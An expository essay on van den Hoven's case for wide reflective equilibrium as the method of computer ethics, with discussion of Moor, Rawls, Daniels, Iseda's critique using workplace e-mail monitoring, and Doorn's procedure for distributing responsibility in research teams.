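# Jeroen van den Hoven's "Computer Ethics and Moral Methodology" and wide reflective equilibrium

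## The question of method in computer ethics, and what wide reflective equilibrium is

Computer ethics is the branch of applied ethics that deals with the moral questions computers and information technology raise, such as whether an employer may read its staff's e-mail or who owns a piece of software. Philosophers in the field have disagreed about the answers and about method, meaning what makes an answer justified. In *Computer Ethics and Moral Methodology*, the Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven (1997) argued that the best method available was wide reflective equilibrium (WRE), which John Rawls and Norman Daniels had developed in moral and political philosophy during the 1970s. A person who uses WRE adjusts moral judgments, moral principles and background theories (about what persons are, for example, or how society works) to one another until they agree. Any of these beliefs can be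 revised.

### Why computer ethics had a problem of method

Walter Maner brought the name "computer ethics" into common use in the mid-1970s. He thought the field should use existing philosophical theories, such as the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, which judges actions by how much good they bring about, and Immanuel Kant's ethics, which judges them by whether they respect persons and follow a rule that everyone could adopt. Deborah Johnson took the same approach in her 1985 textbook *Computer Ethics*. According to the editors' introduction to *What is Computer Ethics?*, the opening part of a later textbook, the two differed mainly in that Maner believed computers create some wholly new moral problems, while Johnson saw a "new twist" on familiar ones.

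In *What is Computer Ethics?*, a prize-winning essay in *Metaphilosophy*, James Moor (1985) doubted that applying a theory would usually be enough. He started from a property of computers that he called logical malleability, which means that people can shape a computer to do anything they can describe as inputs, outputs and logical operations connecting them. As a result, people can keep doing new things with computers for which policies either don't exist or seem inadequate. Moor called this a policy vacuum. A conceptual vacuum often underlies it, because people do not yet understand the thing they want a policy about.

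Moor's example was the protection of computer programs. Before anyone can write a sensible rule, they have to decide whether a program is property or more like an idea that nobody owns. If it is property, it might be the expression of an idea, which copyright traditionally covers, or a process, which falls under patent law. They also have to decide whether the machine-readable version is a copy of the version a human can read. Moor pointed out that the answers partly determine the facts, since they settle when two programs count as the same program. A utilitarian therefore needs to know what a copy is before adding up the effects of a ban on copying. Moor contrasted this with a burglar stealing office computers, where the computers are incidental and ordinary law and ethics already cover the case.

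Moor's definition of computer ethics included justifying policies, and he thought general ethics was essential to it. But he wrote much more about why policy vacuums arise than about what would justify filling them one way rather than another.

Reasoning by analogy was another option, but American copyright law shows its limits. As Moor recounted in *Reason, Relativity, and Responsibility in Computer Ethics*, an early twentieth-century attempt to copyright piano rolls failed because humans could not read them. In the 1960s, programmers began submitting readable printouts of their programs to protect the machine versions, which humans could not read. Copyright eventually expanded to cover the machine versions too. An analogy with the piano roll would have led someone to refuse protection, while an analogy with the printed book would have led them to grant it, and neither gives a reason to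 prefer it to the other. Iseda, in *Information ethics and its methodology*, found the same gap in arguments about e-mail at work. One can list the ways e-mail resembles a letter or a phone call and still have to explain why any of them matters morally.

In *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, Floridi and Sanders (2002) judged that computer ethics had studied single cases intensively, mostly by analogy, and that this had produced inconsistencies and too few general principles. They also discussed Donn Parker, who in 1981 had people vote on scenarios and concluded from their disagreement that there was no such thing as computer ethics. Floridi and Sanders answered that disagreement about a question does not show that it has no answer. That seems right, but it does not explain how to tell a good answer from a bad one when theories conflict and there is no settled practice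 to follow.

### Considered judgments and the narrow version

The idea behind reflective equilibrium first appeared in the philosophy of logic. Nelson Goodman proposed in 1955 that we justify rules of inference by checking them against the particular inferences we accept, and correct particular inferences when they break rules we are unwilling to give up. Rawls named the procedure and made it prominent in ethics. His main account of it is a short section of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), the revised edition of his 1971 book.

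The procedure starts from considered judgments. These are the moral judgments a person makes under conditions that favour getting the answer right. Rawls set aside judgments made with hesitation or little confidence, judgments made when upset or frightened, and judgments made by someone who stands to gain from the answer. The person must have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly, and being reasonably well informed is part of the ability. The judgments need not concern single cases. "One ought to keep one's promises" can be a considered judgment as much as "what he did was wrong because it hurt her". Both examples come from *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a Harvard course handout that lays the narrow version out as a recipe:

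1. Start with your initial moral judgments.
2. Filter them to obtain your considered judgments.
3. Propose a set of principles that would account for those judgments.
4. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, revise one of them.
5. Repeat the fourth step until no conflict remains.

Rawls compared the third step to the work of a linguist, who looks for rules that sort sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones as a native speaker would. The comparison fails at the fourth step, because a speaker doesn't revise her sense of grammar to fit the rules, whereas a person who sees an attractive principle may decide that some of her own judgments were mistaken. Rawls thought this especially likely when she can explain what misled her.

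Daniels gave an example of such a change in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* (2003). Many people at first think that rationing medical care by age is as unacceptable as rationing it by race. Then they notice that everyone ages but nobody changes race, so a rule that treats the old differently from the young need not leave one person worse off than another if it applies over whole lifetimes. Some conclude that rationing by age may be acceptable under certain conditions.

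An equilibrium is narrow when a person considers only principles that roughly match the judgments she already has and removes the remaining inconsistencies. The result is a tidier description of her existing moral outlook. Two people with different outlooks can each reach a narrow equilibrium without the procedure giving either of them a reason to change outlook.

R. M. Hare in 1973 and Peter Singer in 1974 accused Rawls of subjectivism. Weissbord sets out their arguments in *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories*. Hare objected to Rawls's remark that, for the purposes of his book, only the views of the reader and the author count. If they enjoy "a cosy unanimity", Hare said, they will congratulate themselves on having found the truth. He thought that people's actual moral judgments could only test an anthropological theory about what people think they ought to do. Singer asked why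 such judgments should serve as fixed points when they might come from discarded religions or from customs that once helped a group survive. He added that people from two societies could end up with different theories, each "valid" for its holder, and that neither person would be wrong.

The charge is strong against the narrow version. A person can hold a prejudice calmly and confidently, with nothing to gain from it, so it meets all of Rawls's conditions and shapes the principles. O'Neil (1976) defended Rawls in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, arguing that objectivity in ethics, as in science, requires only a rational procedure for justifying principles, and that every such procedure appeals to consensus at some point. Rawls had a further defence, because he had already said that moral philosophy is concerned with a more demanding kind of equilibrium, in which a person considers every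 description to which she might plausibly conform her judgments, "together with all relevant philosophical arguments for them", and her sense of justice may shift radically. He doubted that anyone could complete such a review, but a philosopher can compare the leading views, as Rawls compared his theory of justice with utilitarianism. He introduced the labels "narrow" and "wide" slightly later, in a lecture published in the mid-1970s.

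### Daniels's wide version

Daniels worked out what the wider review involves in a 1979 article, *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics*. Philosophers commonly took a moral theory to consist of moral judgments plus the principles that account for them. With only these two tiers, Daniels argued, the problem of justification becomes intractable unless one grants the judgments a privileged status, and that was the assumption Hare and Singer had attacked. He therefore described wide reflective equilibrium as coherence among three sets of beliefs held by one person:

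- (a) considered moral judgments;
- (b) moral principles;
- (c) relevant background theories.

The third set includes theories of the person, moral development, fair procedure and the role of morality in society, along with general social theory. These theories, some of which have moral content, provide arguments for and against competing principles, so a person can still reject a principle that fits their judgments perfectly and accept a rival. Coherence requires the beliefs to be consistent and some of them to support or explain others.

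A third set of beliefs is of little use if it repeats what is in the first. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Reflective Equilibrium*, gives the example of someone who judges that nobody should be very badly off and wants a principle of justice to match. This person already thinks that nobody should be badly off except through a genuine choice of their own, and now adds the theory that nobody is responsible for their choices. Together, these two beliefs support the principle. But if the person's only ground for denying responsibility is the original judgment that nobody should be very badly off, the principle gains no new support.

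Daniels ruled this out with an independence constraint. If A is the set of the person's considered judgments, A₁ the subset that constrains the principles and A₂ the subset that constrains the background theories, then "some interesting, nontrivial portions" of A₁ and A₂ must be disjoint. His reason came from science, where a generalisation can fit every observation by accident and researchers recognise a law partly by the support it receives from connected theory. The Harvard handout raises a fair difficulty about the word "constrain". In equilibrium the principles should account for all the considered judgments, so in one sense A₁ is the whole of A, and nothing in A₂ could lie outside it. The requirement is easier to apply by asking whether the person would still have reason to accept the background theory if she gave up the judgments that favour her principle.

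The handout also gives a reason to doubt Daniels's interpretation of Rawls, who had argued that moral theory is largely independent of the theory of meaning and the problem of personal identity. Daniels's version has nonetheless become the standard one. There is a separate, continuing dispute about whether coherence of this kind can justify anything.

### One round of revision: an invented case

In an invented case, a town library installs a lending system that keeps a permanent log of every title each member borrows or opens as an e-book. The librarian has to decide whether to leave the log on.

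She begins with three considered judgments: it would be wrong to show a member's log to his employer, it is fine to record who has a book until it comes back, and it is fine to keep the full log, because members agreed to the terms when they joined and only staff can see it. She then finds a principle that fits all three, which is that a library may hold any information its members have agreed to give, as long as it passes nothing to outsiders. Her judgments and the principle agree, so she has reached a narrow equilibrium, and the log stays on.

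Now she brings in background theories. One is the empirical theory that people who know of a permanent record avoid books on illness, sex or radical politics, even if nobody ever consults the record. The other concerns persons and the purpose of public libraries. People form their convictions partly by trying out ideas they may later reject, and a public library exists to let them do so unobserved. If these theories are right, the log does damage just by existing, which counts against her principle that the wrong lies entirely in disclosure to outsiders. She drafts a replacement: the library may keep information that identifies a reader only for as long as lending requires it.

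The new principle fits her judgments about the employer and about books out on loan, but it conflicts with her approval of the full log. She asks herself why she approved of it and realises that she was picturing the old paper loan card, which staff threw away when the book came back. The log is more like a diary of someone's reading, so she gives up that judgment. Then a member who is writing a family history asks the library to keep a list of everything he borrows. The librarian is confident that this is harmless, although her new principle forbids it. This time she revises the principle, adding an exception for readers who ask for a record and can delete it when they like.

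She still has to check independence. If her only reason for the theory about persons were her unease about library logs, the theory would add nothing. But she would hold it even without that unease, because of her views on secret ballots and on teachers who punish students for trying out an opinion. The empirical theory rests on evidence about borrowing. If that evidence showed that borrowing of sensitive titles did not change when libraries introduced logs, she would have to drop the theory and reconsider her first principle.

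### Van den Hoven's publications on method

Van den Hoven first presented his argument at ETHICOMP96, a conference in Madrid. *Computer Ethics and Moral Methodology* (1996) is on pages 444 to 454 of the proceedings. In a keynote at the same conference, Moor rejected "Routine Ethics", the view that established laws and norms settle problems in computing as they do elsewhere.

The journal article with the same title followed in 1997 in *Metaphilosophy* (volume 28, pages 234–248), which had published Moor's essay in 1985. In the abstract, van den Hoven presents WRE as a way out of a false dilemma between case-based and principle-based ethics, and calls it the best available model of practical moral reasoning for computer ethics. In an undated abstract with the same title, he calls it only "an adequate model".

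Van den Hoven returned to the subject in two handbook chapters. *Moral Methodology and Information Technology* (2008) appeared in *The Handbook of Information and Computer Ethics*, edited by Kenneth Himma and Herman Tavani (Wiley, pages 49–69). *The use of normative theories in computer ethics* (2010) appeared in *The Cambridge Handbook of Information and Computer Ethics*, edited by Luciano Floridi. In the 2010 chapter, he cites the 1997 article and still favours a coherence model along the lines of WRE, but he describes it as a sketch of how sensible people proceed and denies that it is a method in the strict sense. Much of the rest of the chapter is about the design of technology.

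## Van den Hoven's case against top-down theory and against pure case judgment

Van den Hoven called the choice between principle-based and case-based, or particularist, ethics a false dilemma, but both approaches have serious arguments behind them.

### The attractions of theory

A top-down theorist derives the verdict on a case from a general principle and a description of the facts. This makes verdicts consistent, because if a principle makes it wrong for one employer to read staff e-mail, it is wrong for every employer in the same position. It also makes the reasoning public, because anyone who doubts the verdict can check the principle, the facts and the inference from them to the verdict. And a principle can guide people where intuition offers little help. People have had centuries to form judgments about theft and broken promises, but their reactions to a technology a few months old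 may reflect little more than unfamiliarity.

Moor (1999), in *Just consequentialism and computing*, developed a careful theory of this kind. He treated every action as an instance of a policy, which must first pass an impartiality test adapted from the philosopher Bernard Gert. One describes the act by its morally relevant features and asks whether a rational person, not knowing who would gain or lose, could allow everyone to act that way. Among the policies that pass, one then looks for good consequences, though not necessarily the best possible.

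A company that secretly puts defective computer chips in its products is following a policy that, in general terms, allows manufacturers to deceive buyers about goods that may seriously harm them. No rational person would allow everyone to do that, since she would be at risk too. A householder whose electronic system reports intruders to the police also causes harm, but the general policy is to harm, within limits, people who are unjustly harming you. Moor thought an impartial person could accept that policy, because others who follow it will not harm her unless she harms them first.

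### The attractions of judging case by case

Particularists reply that the same feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. A program's speed is normally a reason to install it, but if the program forges invoices, its speed counts against installing it. A principle that listed every such exception would never end. On this view, a person of good judgment looks closely at the case and sees what matters in it.

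Other critics of theory deny that all values fit on one scale. In *The Fragmentation of Value*, Nagel (1977) distinguished practical conflict from other difficult choices. A choice between chemotherapy and surgery can be hard merely because nobody knows which will work better. In a practical conflict, a person may be fairly sure of the outcomes and know all the pros and cons, yet be unable to combine them in a single evaluation. She cannot even call them evenly balanced, because that would require comparable quantities. In the worst cases, each option seems decisively right, and whichever she picks, she acts against reasons she cannot claim to have outweighed. Nagel doubted that ranking the values would help, because even if one value usually takes priority over another, a large amount of the lesser value will outweigh a small amount of the greater.

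Nagel did not conclude that such decisions are irrational. In a passage that van den Hoven quotes in his 2010 chapter, he suggested that people may be able to resolve particular conflicts even if they can't state general principles that explain their solutions. He compared the search for a single theory of right action to the search for a single theory of how to decide what to believe. The comparison is good, since historians competently weigh conflicting documents without a formula.

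Van den Hoven also discusses "anti-theorists" such as Bernard Williams, Annette Baier and John McDowell, who deny that all correct moral judgments follow from timeless principles and that theory can settle every disagreement. He thinks computer ethicists should take these objections seriously. He even has some sympathy for Richard Posner, an American appeals judge who thought academic moral theory useless in practice, and calls Posner's attack "coarse-grained, but not unfounded".

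If two people study the same case and see different things in it, pure case judgment leaves them little more to say to each other. Nagel himself later wrote in his London Review of Books essay "Types of Intuition" that "some move into theory seems unavoidable" in response to deep disagreements.

### The argument of 1997

The argument in the abstract of van den Hoven's 1997 article can be set out like this:

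1. Applied ethics, including computer ethics, has not resolved what justifies a moral judgment.
2. The choice between principles and cases is a false dilemma.
3. A method for computer ethics should not pretend to turn out decisions almost mechanically.
4. It should still hold people to the ideal of justifying their judgments to one another in public.
5. WRE avoids the false dilemma, offers no "quasi-algorithmic" procedure and keeps the ideal of public justification.
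6. Therefore WRE offers the best solution to the problem of justification, and the best available model of practical moral reasoning for computer ethics.

The requirements in steps 3 and 4 are implicit, but Van den Hoven presents WRE's ability to meet them as a merit. He calls the ideal "communicative transparency in discursive public justification" and describes it as regulative, meaning that people should aim at it even if they never fully achieve it. A person who uses WRE can't prove her verdict as one proves a theorem, but she owes others an account of the judgments, principles and background theories behind it.

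Iseda quotes and disputes another passage, on page 243 of the article, where van den Hoven says that moral justification has no foundation and that there are "only relations of noncontradiction, consonance and connectedness" among beliefs. This goes further than saying that ethicists should use both principles and cases, since someone could use both and still hold that the principles have an authority of their own.

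Exposing a false dilemma shows only that a third option exists. To show that WRE is the best option, van den Hoven also needs the requirements about procedure and public justification, and top-down theorists would say they meet the latter better than anyone. An example in Brey (2000), *Method in Computer Ethics*, weakens their claim. Suppose a researcher shows that search engines violate privacy as a particular theory defines it. A reader who rejects the theory need not accept that search engines raise a privacy problem at all, but might have been convinced by a study that began from a loose, everyday idea of privacy. Anyone can inspect the derivation, but only people who accept the theory have reason to accept its conclusion.

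Brey also cites the 1997 article when he says that computer ethics often involves applying existing moral theory, and he gives "weighing moral principles against considered moral judgments" as an example. On this reading, van den Hoven was telling ethicists how to apply moral theories and did not object to ethicists having such theories.

### Value pluralism

In section 4.2 of the 2010 chapter, van den Hoven argues that values come from several sources, so any theory built on only one of them will be too narrow. This argument does not appear in the 1997 abstract. He uses Nagel's list of five types of value: utility, general rights, special obligations, commitments to one's own projects, and perfectionist ends, meaning ideals of human excellence. All five can bear on one decision. For example, a hospital engineer might have to decide whether to release patient records to a research team. The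 research would help future patients, but current patients have a right to confidentiality. She also has duties to the hospital as her employer, has spent years building the research database, and believes that advancing knowledge is worthwhile in itself.

Van den Hoven argues that people can look at an action's results or its motives, and can take their own point of view or an impartial one. He says these points of view are equally valid, other things being equal, so it cannot be true that only consequences count or that only compliance with a formal principle of duty counts. People have to decide case by case how much a personal project should count against the general good.

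A utilitarian could accept the description of how people value things and reject the conclusion. Parents care more about their own children than about strangers, and a utilitarian can say that this is good because children do better when parents behave that way. Total happiness can justify the parents' conduct even if they aren't thinking about it. So the argument depends on the assumption that the different points of view are equally valid, which a utilitarian denies. Nagel's cases of practical conflict support pluralism better, because in them a single measure seems to leave something out even when all the facts are known.

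Van den Hoven also defends a pluralism of concepts, which he takes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. An invasion of privacy may involve theft, discrimination, economic disadvantage or a loss of moral autonomy, and a discussion of online privacy may need to mention personal relationships, the duties of professionals, and costs and benefits. An ethicist who used only one kind of concept would miss some of the wrongs. This claim is more modest and easier to accept, since a utilitarian might also want all of these concepts to notice all the harms.

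### Software copying and the problem of relevant description

A principle applies to an act only under some description, so the choice of vocabulary matters when principles are applied top-down. In section 4.3, van den Hoven takes this point from Elizabeth Anscombe, who observed that a single act falls under many principles. His example is copying a program for a friend. Gert (1999) discussed this case in *Common morality and computing*, replying to an essay by Helen Nissenbaum. One person may call the act "helping a friend" and another "illegally copying a software program". Gert preferred to describe it as violating a morally acceptable law to gain some benefit. He held that no impartial rational person would publicly allow the act under that description.

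Van den Hoven takes the example to show that pluralism does not lead to relativism. Two people may disagree about copying because one has described the act too narrowly, and the other can point out what is missing. For example, "helping a friend" is an accurate description of the act, but it leaves out the law and the software's owner.

But Gert's description also leaves out the fact that the friend could never have afforded the program, so the owner loses no sale. It also relies mainly on the fact that the copying is illegal. Weckert argued in *Intellectual property rights and computer software* that unauthorised copying is not obviously wrong, except insofar as it is wrong to act illegally. If that is right, Gert's verdict would be of little help in deciding what copyright law should be, which computer ethicists also have to do. One can argue about which description is best, as van den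 Hoven says, but the argument draws on judgments about what matters in the case. The principle cannot supply these judgments, because one has to choose a description before applying it.

### Four constraints and a middle ground

Van den Hoven lists only a few constraints on moral thinking in the 2010 chapter. People must be able to explain why they hold certain moral beliefs and not others. They must do everything in their power to free their actions from ignorance, error and bias. They must also remove inconsistencies among their moral beliefs, which typically requires applying the principle of supervenience, according to which two things cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral respect.

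Van den Hoven illustrates supervenience with an example from R. M. Hare. Saying that room 13 is nice and room 12 is not is contradictory if the two rooms are similar in all relevant respects. Similarly, someone who condemns a stranger for copying a program but excuses a colleague has to name a relevant difference between the two acts.

Naming a difference is easy because no two acts are exactly alike. For example, the colleague may have made the copy on a Tuesday. Nothing in supervenience alone rules out the day of the week as a relevant difference, so even a strict particularist can accept supervenience. Van den Hoven treats it as interchangeable with "the universalizability of moral considerations", which people often take to be the stronger claim that a reason in one case is a reason wherever the same feature occurs. The example of the invoice forger's fast program illustrates why particularists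 reject that claim. The constraint therefore either excludes almost nobody or needs a defence against particularism, which the chapter does not provide.

Within these constraints, van den Hoven looks for a middle ground between generalists and particularists, and he places WRE there. He rejects both particularism and what he calls the "simple engineering view" of application, which he compares to the deductive-nomological model of explanation in physics. On that model, a physicist explains an event by deducing it from a law of nature and the initial conditions. On the engineering view, one likewise deduces a moral verdict from a principle and the facts of the case. In a coherence model, by contrast, general principles give moral beliefs some logical structure, while the details of a case still matter.

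Van den Hoven admits that no standard procedure resolves conflicts between different types of value, so he relies on practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a situation. This makes the ideal of public justification harder to meet. If the hospital engineer says only that confidentiality outweighed research, her colleagues have nothing to check. But they can ask her to explain her judgment and to say whether she would decide the same way about a different research team. Her answers could expose a bias or an inconsistency, though they would not prove her right.

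### Ultra-violent computer games

Van den Hoven tests the main ethical theories on games such as *Grand Theft Auto* and *Manhunt*. Players of such games may run extermination camps, kill people for snuff movies or run people over for points. Many parents feel there is something wrong with playing these games, and he asks whether the theories can explain what it is.

A utilitarian would judge a violent video game by the suffering it causes, but the suffering in the game is only virtual. John Stuart Mill allowed that a harmless act might still be wrong if it gave offence, but nobody would be offended if a group of friends made a game and played it in secret. The utilitarian might then argue that players will treat real people worse. Van den Hoven answers that there is no conclusive evidence of this, and that a statistical link would not by itself show that the games cause violence. Even if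 they did cause violence in a small percentage of players, the harm might not outweigh the "long happy hours of gaming for the millions".

Kant's ethics seems to do no better. The player uses no real person merely as a means, and everyone could spend part of the day on violent games without contradiction. Van den Hoven considers two ways of extending the theory to cover such games. Kant opposed cruelty to animals because he thought it damages a person's character and makes cruelty to humans more likely, and the same might hold for cruelty to virtual people. Kant also thought that people have a duty to develop their own capacities, and a player who rehearses killing, with no artistic or educational purpose, may fail to respect the humanity in himself.

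Van den Hoven finds an Aristotelian explanation more natural. He quotes the philosopher Matt McCormick's argument that people who take part in simulations of wrongful acts are "cultivating the wrong sort of character". He also sees promise in an approach inspired by David Hume, which holds that empathy is central to moral judgment and that violent games hinder its development. But which theory helps most depends on the facts. Van den Hoven adds that if conclusive evidence showed that players become violent in the real world, "we would probably stop worrying about their moral characters" and give a straightforward utilitarian reason instead.

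The example shows why someone might want several theories available, but it is weaker evidence against the utilitarian and the Kantian. Van den Hoven gives no reason for dismissing the duty to oneself, which identifies much the same wrong as the Aristotelian account. He also treats the parents' unease as something a good theory has to explain, but a utilitarian could answer that the parents are mistaken if nobody is harmed.

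Someone using WRE would have to take that answer seriously, because she can revise any of her beliefs. She might ask whether the parents feel the same about a novel narrated by a murderer, or about an actor who plays one every night. If they don't, she would look for a relevant difference, such as the points that players earn for killing. She would also need to know whether the games dull empathy. If they don't, and she finds no other difference, she might give up the judgment that playing them is wrong. Van den Hoven does not work through the example in this way.

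### Whether a more sophisticated theory escapes

Much of this argument is aimed at a theorist who recognises one value, deduces verdicts from it and always expects an answer, which does not describe Moor. He counted life, happiness and autonomy as core goods and accepted that people rank them differently. He also expected impartial people to disagree about some policies. He compared making policy to sailing, where a sailor must avoid the reefs but may reasonably choose among many other courses and correct them on the way. Gert likewise said that common morality usually gives no unique answer in controversial cases, but does separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. In the 2010 chapter, van den Hoven presents Moor's approach as a paradigm of value pluralism.

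The problem of relevant description still affects such a theory. Moor discussed a graduate student who receives an illegal copy of a word processor that she could never have bought. He argued that if someone may break the law here to benefit a friend, others may break other laws whenever they think it will help somebody, and no impartial person would accept that risk. But one could describe the policy more narrowly, as copying a program for a person who could not have paid for it, and that policy gives nobody permission to break other laws. *Software Piracy in Research* (2015) starts from the idea that copyright gives people an incentive to create by protecting authors' rights, and concludes that piracy by researchers who cannot afford a licence may sometimes be justified. Moor's argument and this one both apply general moral theory carefully but reach different conclusions, and choosing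 between them requires judging which features of the case matter.

Case judgments also helped shape Moor's theory. He added the test of impartiality because ordinary consequentialism seemed insensitive to justice, which amounts to revising a principle in light of considered judgments. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that some appeal to such judgments is unavoidable, because nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts. If so, a theory like Moor's is something a person might accept after using WRE, rather than a rival to it. She could then apply the theory from the top down in most cases, as long as she remained willing to revise it.

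A theorist who claims a separate foundation for the principle is harder to answer. Hare thought that utilitarianism follows from the logic of moral words and the facts about what people prefer. He also thought that people should follow fairly simple rules in everyday life, because they calculate badly and favour themselves. A theorist like this can accept most of what van den Hoven says about special obligations, rights and practical wisdom, but insist that utility justifies all of it and that no intuition about a case could count against the principle of utility. Refuting this position requires showing that the derivation fails, which neither Nagel's list of values nor the example of violent games does.

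## Objections to the method and attempts to use it

Van den Hoven denies that moral justification has a foundation, which commits him to coherentism, the view that a belief is justified by how well it fits with one's other beliefs. In a reply to the 1997 article, Iseda agreed that wide reflective equilibrium is useful in applied ethics, but he thought that van den Hoven and many others had misunderstood what justifies its results.

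### Why coherence may not be enough

Iseda's example is whether a company may read the e-mail its employees send at work. When he wrote, a 1986 US federal law protected e-mail but allowed monitoring in several situations, such as when one party to the message had consented. Courts had so far sided with employers. Some studies suggested that many people, including managers, thought monitoring was wrong even if it was legal. It was still unsettled what the law and company policies ought to be.

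Iseda had no objection to using WRE to find out what a judgment depends on. For example, a woman who opposes private e-mail at the office may realise she has been assuming that it makes people less productive. If she looks for evidence and finds no such effect, she has a reason to doubt her judgment. But Iseda rejected Daniels's further claim that coherence is evidence for the view a person ends up with.

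He imagined two people with extreme views. One thinks monitoring is always acceptable, even where laws and company policies forbid it, and the other thinks it is always wrong, even where they permit it. Both may become more moderate as they consider moral principles and background theories, but the opponent of monitoring will probably still want more privacy than the supporter. Even people who start from the same judgments may end up disagreeing, since one may find Kant's ethics convincing and another may dismiss it. And if only coherence matters, an extremist need not become more moderate, because he can reach equilibrium by rejecting every principle that conflicts with his view.

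This is a serious problem for van den Hoven because he put so much weight on public justification. The supporter and the opponent could each explain in full how their beliefs fit together without giving the other a reason to change their view. Daniels's independence constraint does not help, because it only stops a person from counting the same judgment twice, and both of them could satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Catherine Elgin's worry that what people accept is "fraught with idiosyncrasy and vulnerable to vagaries of history and personality". Rawls proposed reflective equilibrium to address such worries, but if the result depends on where a person starts, her history and personality still influence it.

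### Replies on behalf of coherence

A defender of the method can appeal to background theories that both sides share. The philosopher Kai Nielsen suggested treating non-moral theories as a fairly fixed point and adding information and arguments until people agree. He admitted that this would not work for people whose worldviews have too little in common. Iseda answered by citing Margaret Holmgren, who had examined various moral disagreements and concluded that agreement on the facts was never enough to resolve them. Suppose psychologists show that private e-mail is very important for employees' mental health. This has no bearing on monitoring unless one also believes that employees ought to be mentally healthy, which a person can deny without contradiction.

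Holmgren's point is correct, but most employers would probably say that their employees' mental health matters, though less than preventing leaks. Psychologists could tell them how much harm monitoring does, but not how much harm is worth accepting for security.

Another reply is to limit the method to cases where people already agree substantially, as Rawls and Daniels both proposed. Nielsen worried that this makes WRE ethnocentric, because people in different cultures disagree widely about morality and the agreement seems to be that of mainstream Western culture. This objection is a particular problem for computer ethics because, as Iseda noted, e-mail makes it much easier for people in different cultures to deal with one another, so they need standards they can all endorse.

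Rawls's later idea of an overlapping consensus partly answers the charge. People with different religious and philosophical outlooks may accept the same political principles for different reasons. But Rawls left it somewhat open when this would happen, according to *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, which investigates the question by simulating a formal model of reflective equilibrium. Rawls was also concerned with basic matters of justice, and two people who agree that an employer must treat its staff fairly can still disagree about whether it may open their e-mail.

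A defender can also point out that the starting judgments are open to revision. Knight argues that people using WRE should find out what others think and seek experiences that might correct their own biases. A white middle-class man, for instance, might watch a film about the daily lives of black working-class women. Some prejudices may survive this, but Knight says no other method of justification in ethics can guarantee to remove them. This reasonably answers the complaint that WRE merely tidies up prejudice. But Knight explicitly leaves aside cases that involve several people or several equilibria, so if the supporter and the opponent of monitoring both follow his advice and still disagree, he gives them no way to decide between their views.

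### Modest foundationalism and the e-mail example

Iseda concluded that WRE needs something besides coherence, and he recast it as a form of modest foundationalism. On this view, some beliefs justify others because they are more reliable, although people can revise them too. Knight gives a good argument for adding such an element. Two complete sets of judgments, principles and background theories could contradict each other and each be perfectly coherent. If a person reflects fully and accepts one of them, coherence cannot explain why that set is justified for her, since the other is just as coherent. The reason to favour her set is that she actually believes what it contains.

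Knight gave special status to considered judgments. Iseda gave it to principles, because he thought relying on considered judgments would bring back the subjectivism that Hare and Singer had attacked. He described a procedure for a group that needs a common policy on e-mail.

The members begin by comparing their judgments about particular cases. They will disagree about some of these, but probably nobody will want to end the privacy of ordinary post. Each person then gives reasons. A supporter of monitoring might say that the company owns the e-mail system, which implies that a company may look at the contents of whatever it owns. If someone asks why, he may appeal to the right to property. Iseda calls the model foundationalist because each stage uses a more general principle to justify a less general claim.

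The group then tests the principle on other cases, such as whether the company may read a letter because an employee wrote it on company letterhead. If the supporter is reluctant to say yes, he needs a more specific reason that applies to the e-mail system and not to the paper. If he can't find one, he may have to change his mind about the letter. The group also checks each principle's background theories, such as assumptions about productivity, and compares the philosophical arguments for rival principles.

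Finally, the members look for principles they can all endorse. Nobody may simply appeal to self-interest or to a personal ideal that the others do not share. Someone who insists that privacy is absolute will not get the others' agreement if they find that ideal unconvincing, so the group needs an acceptable way to balance competing interests and ideals. Iseda suggests a democratic procedure, or a rule such as preference utilitarianism, which tells people to satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. He expects the procedure to reduce the number of possible equilibria, not to yield a single answer, and he leaves the question of monitoring open.

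The letterhead test makes it harder to see principles as the foundation, because the supporter gives up or narrows his principle in response to a judgment about a single letter. Iseda would say that the test only shows that the supporter had stated a principle he did not hold. That may be true of some people, but others will sincerely believe, until they think of the letter, that owners may inspect anything they own.

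Most of the narrowing in Iseda's model comes from the requirement that everyone can endorse the result, but the members may disagree about how to balance their interests. Majority voting and preference utilitarianism can produce different policies, and a person who thinks privacy is an absolute right has reason to reject both. Iseda was dissatisfied with the procedures Hare and Rawls had proposed for this purpose. He thought a fanatic could satisfy Hare's test by holding his ideal firmly enough, and that Rawls's procedure depended on particular political ideals.

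Van den Hoven could accept much of this. His ideal of public justification is close to Iseda's requirement of collective endorsement, and it is compatible with treating some beliefs as more reliable than others. But he would have to give up the claim that beliefs are justified only by how well they fit together.

### Doorn's procedure for research teams

Iseda did not try his procedure on an actual group, but Neelke Doorn, an engineer and philosopher at Delft University of Technology, tried a similar one. Van den Hoven supervised her doctoral thesis. In *Moral Responsibility in R&D Networks* (2011), Doorn classified the methods that ethicists had taken from Rawls and reviewed recent applications. She reported that ethicists often recommended these methods but rarely applied them, and so knew little about how to collect the necessary data or how well the methods worked.

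Doorn wanted to reduce what political theorists call the problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding anyone who is responsible for something many people helped to cause. She gives the example of a television antenna in Texas that collapsed while a crew was raising it, killing five people. The riggers had improvised an attachment for the lifting cables and underestimated the stress on its bolts by a factor of seven. The bolts were only half as strong as they should have been. The firm that designed the antenna had refused to review the riggers' plan because it feared liability.

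Research teams can leave tasks undone because their members disagree about when someone is responsible. A researcher who thinks in terms of duties may do only what his job description requires, while a colleague who thinks in terms of virtues may believe that a good researcher also explains the technology to the public. In *A procedural approach to distributing responsibilities in R&D networks*, Doorn (2010) proposed that a team need not settle this disagreement if its members can agree on who should do what. She recommended wide reflective equilibrium as an alternative to general theory and particularism, citing van den Hoven's 1997 article.

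Her procedure combines WRE with overlapping consensus. The team first looks for a distribution of tasks that its members can support with reasons acceptable to everyone. Each member then checks whether that distribution fits his or her own judgments, principles and background theories. If it fits for every member, the team has a justified overlapping consensus, though members may accept the distribution for different reasons.

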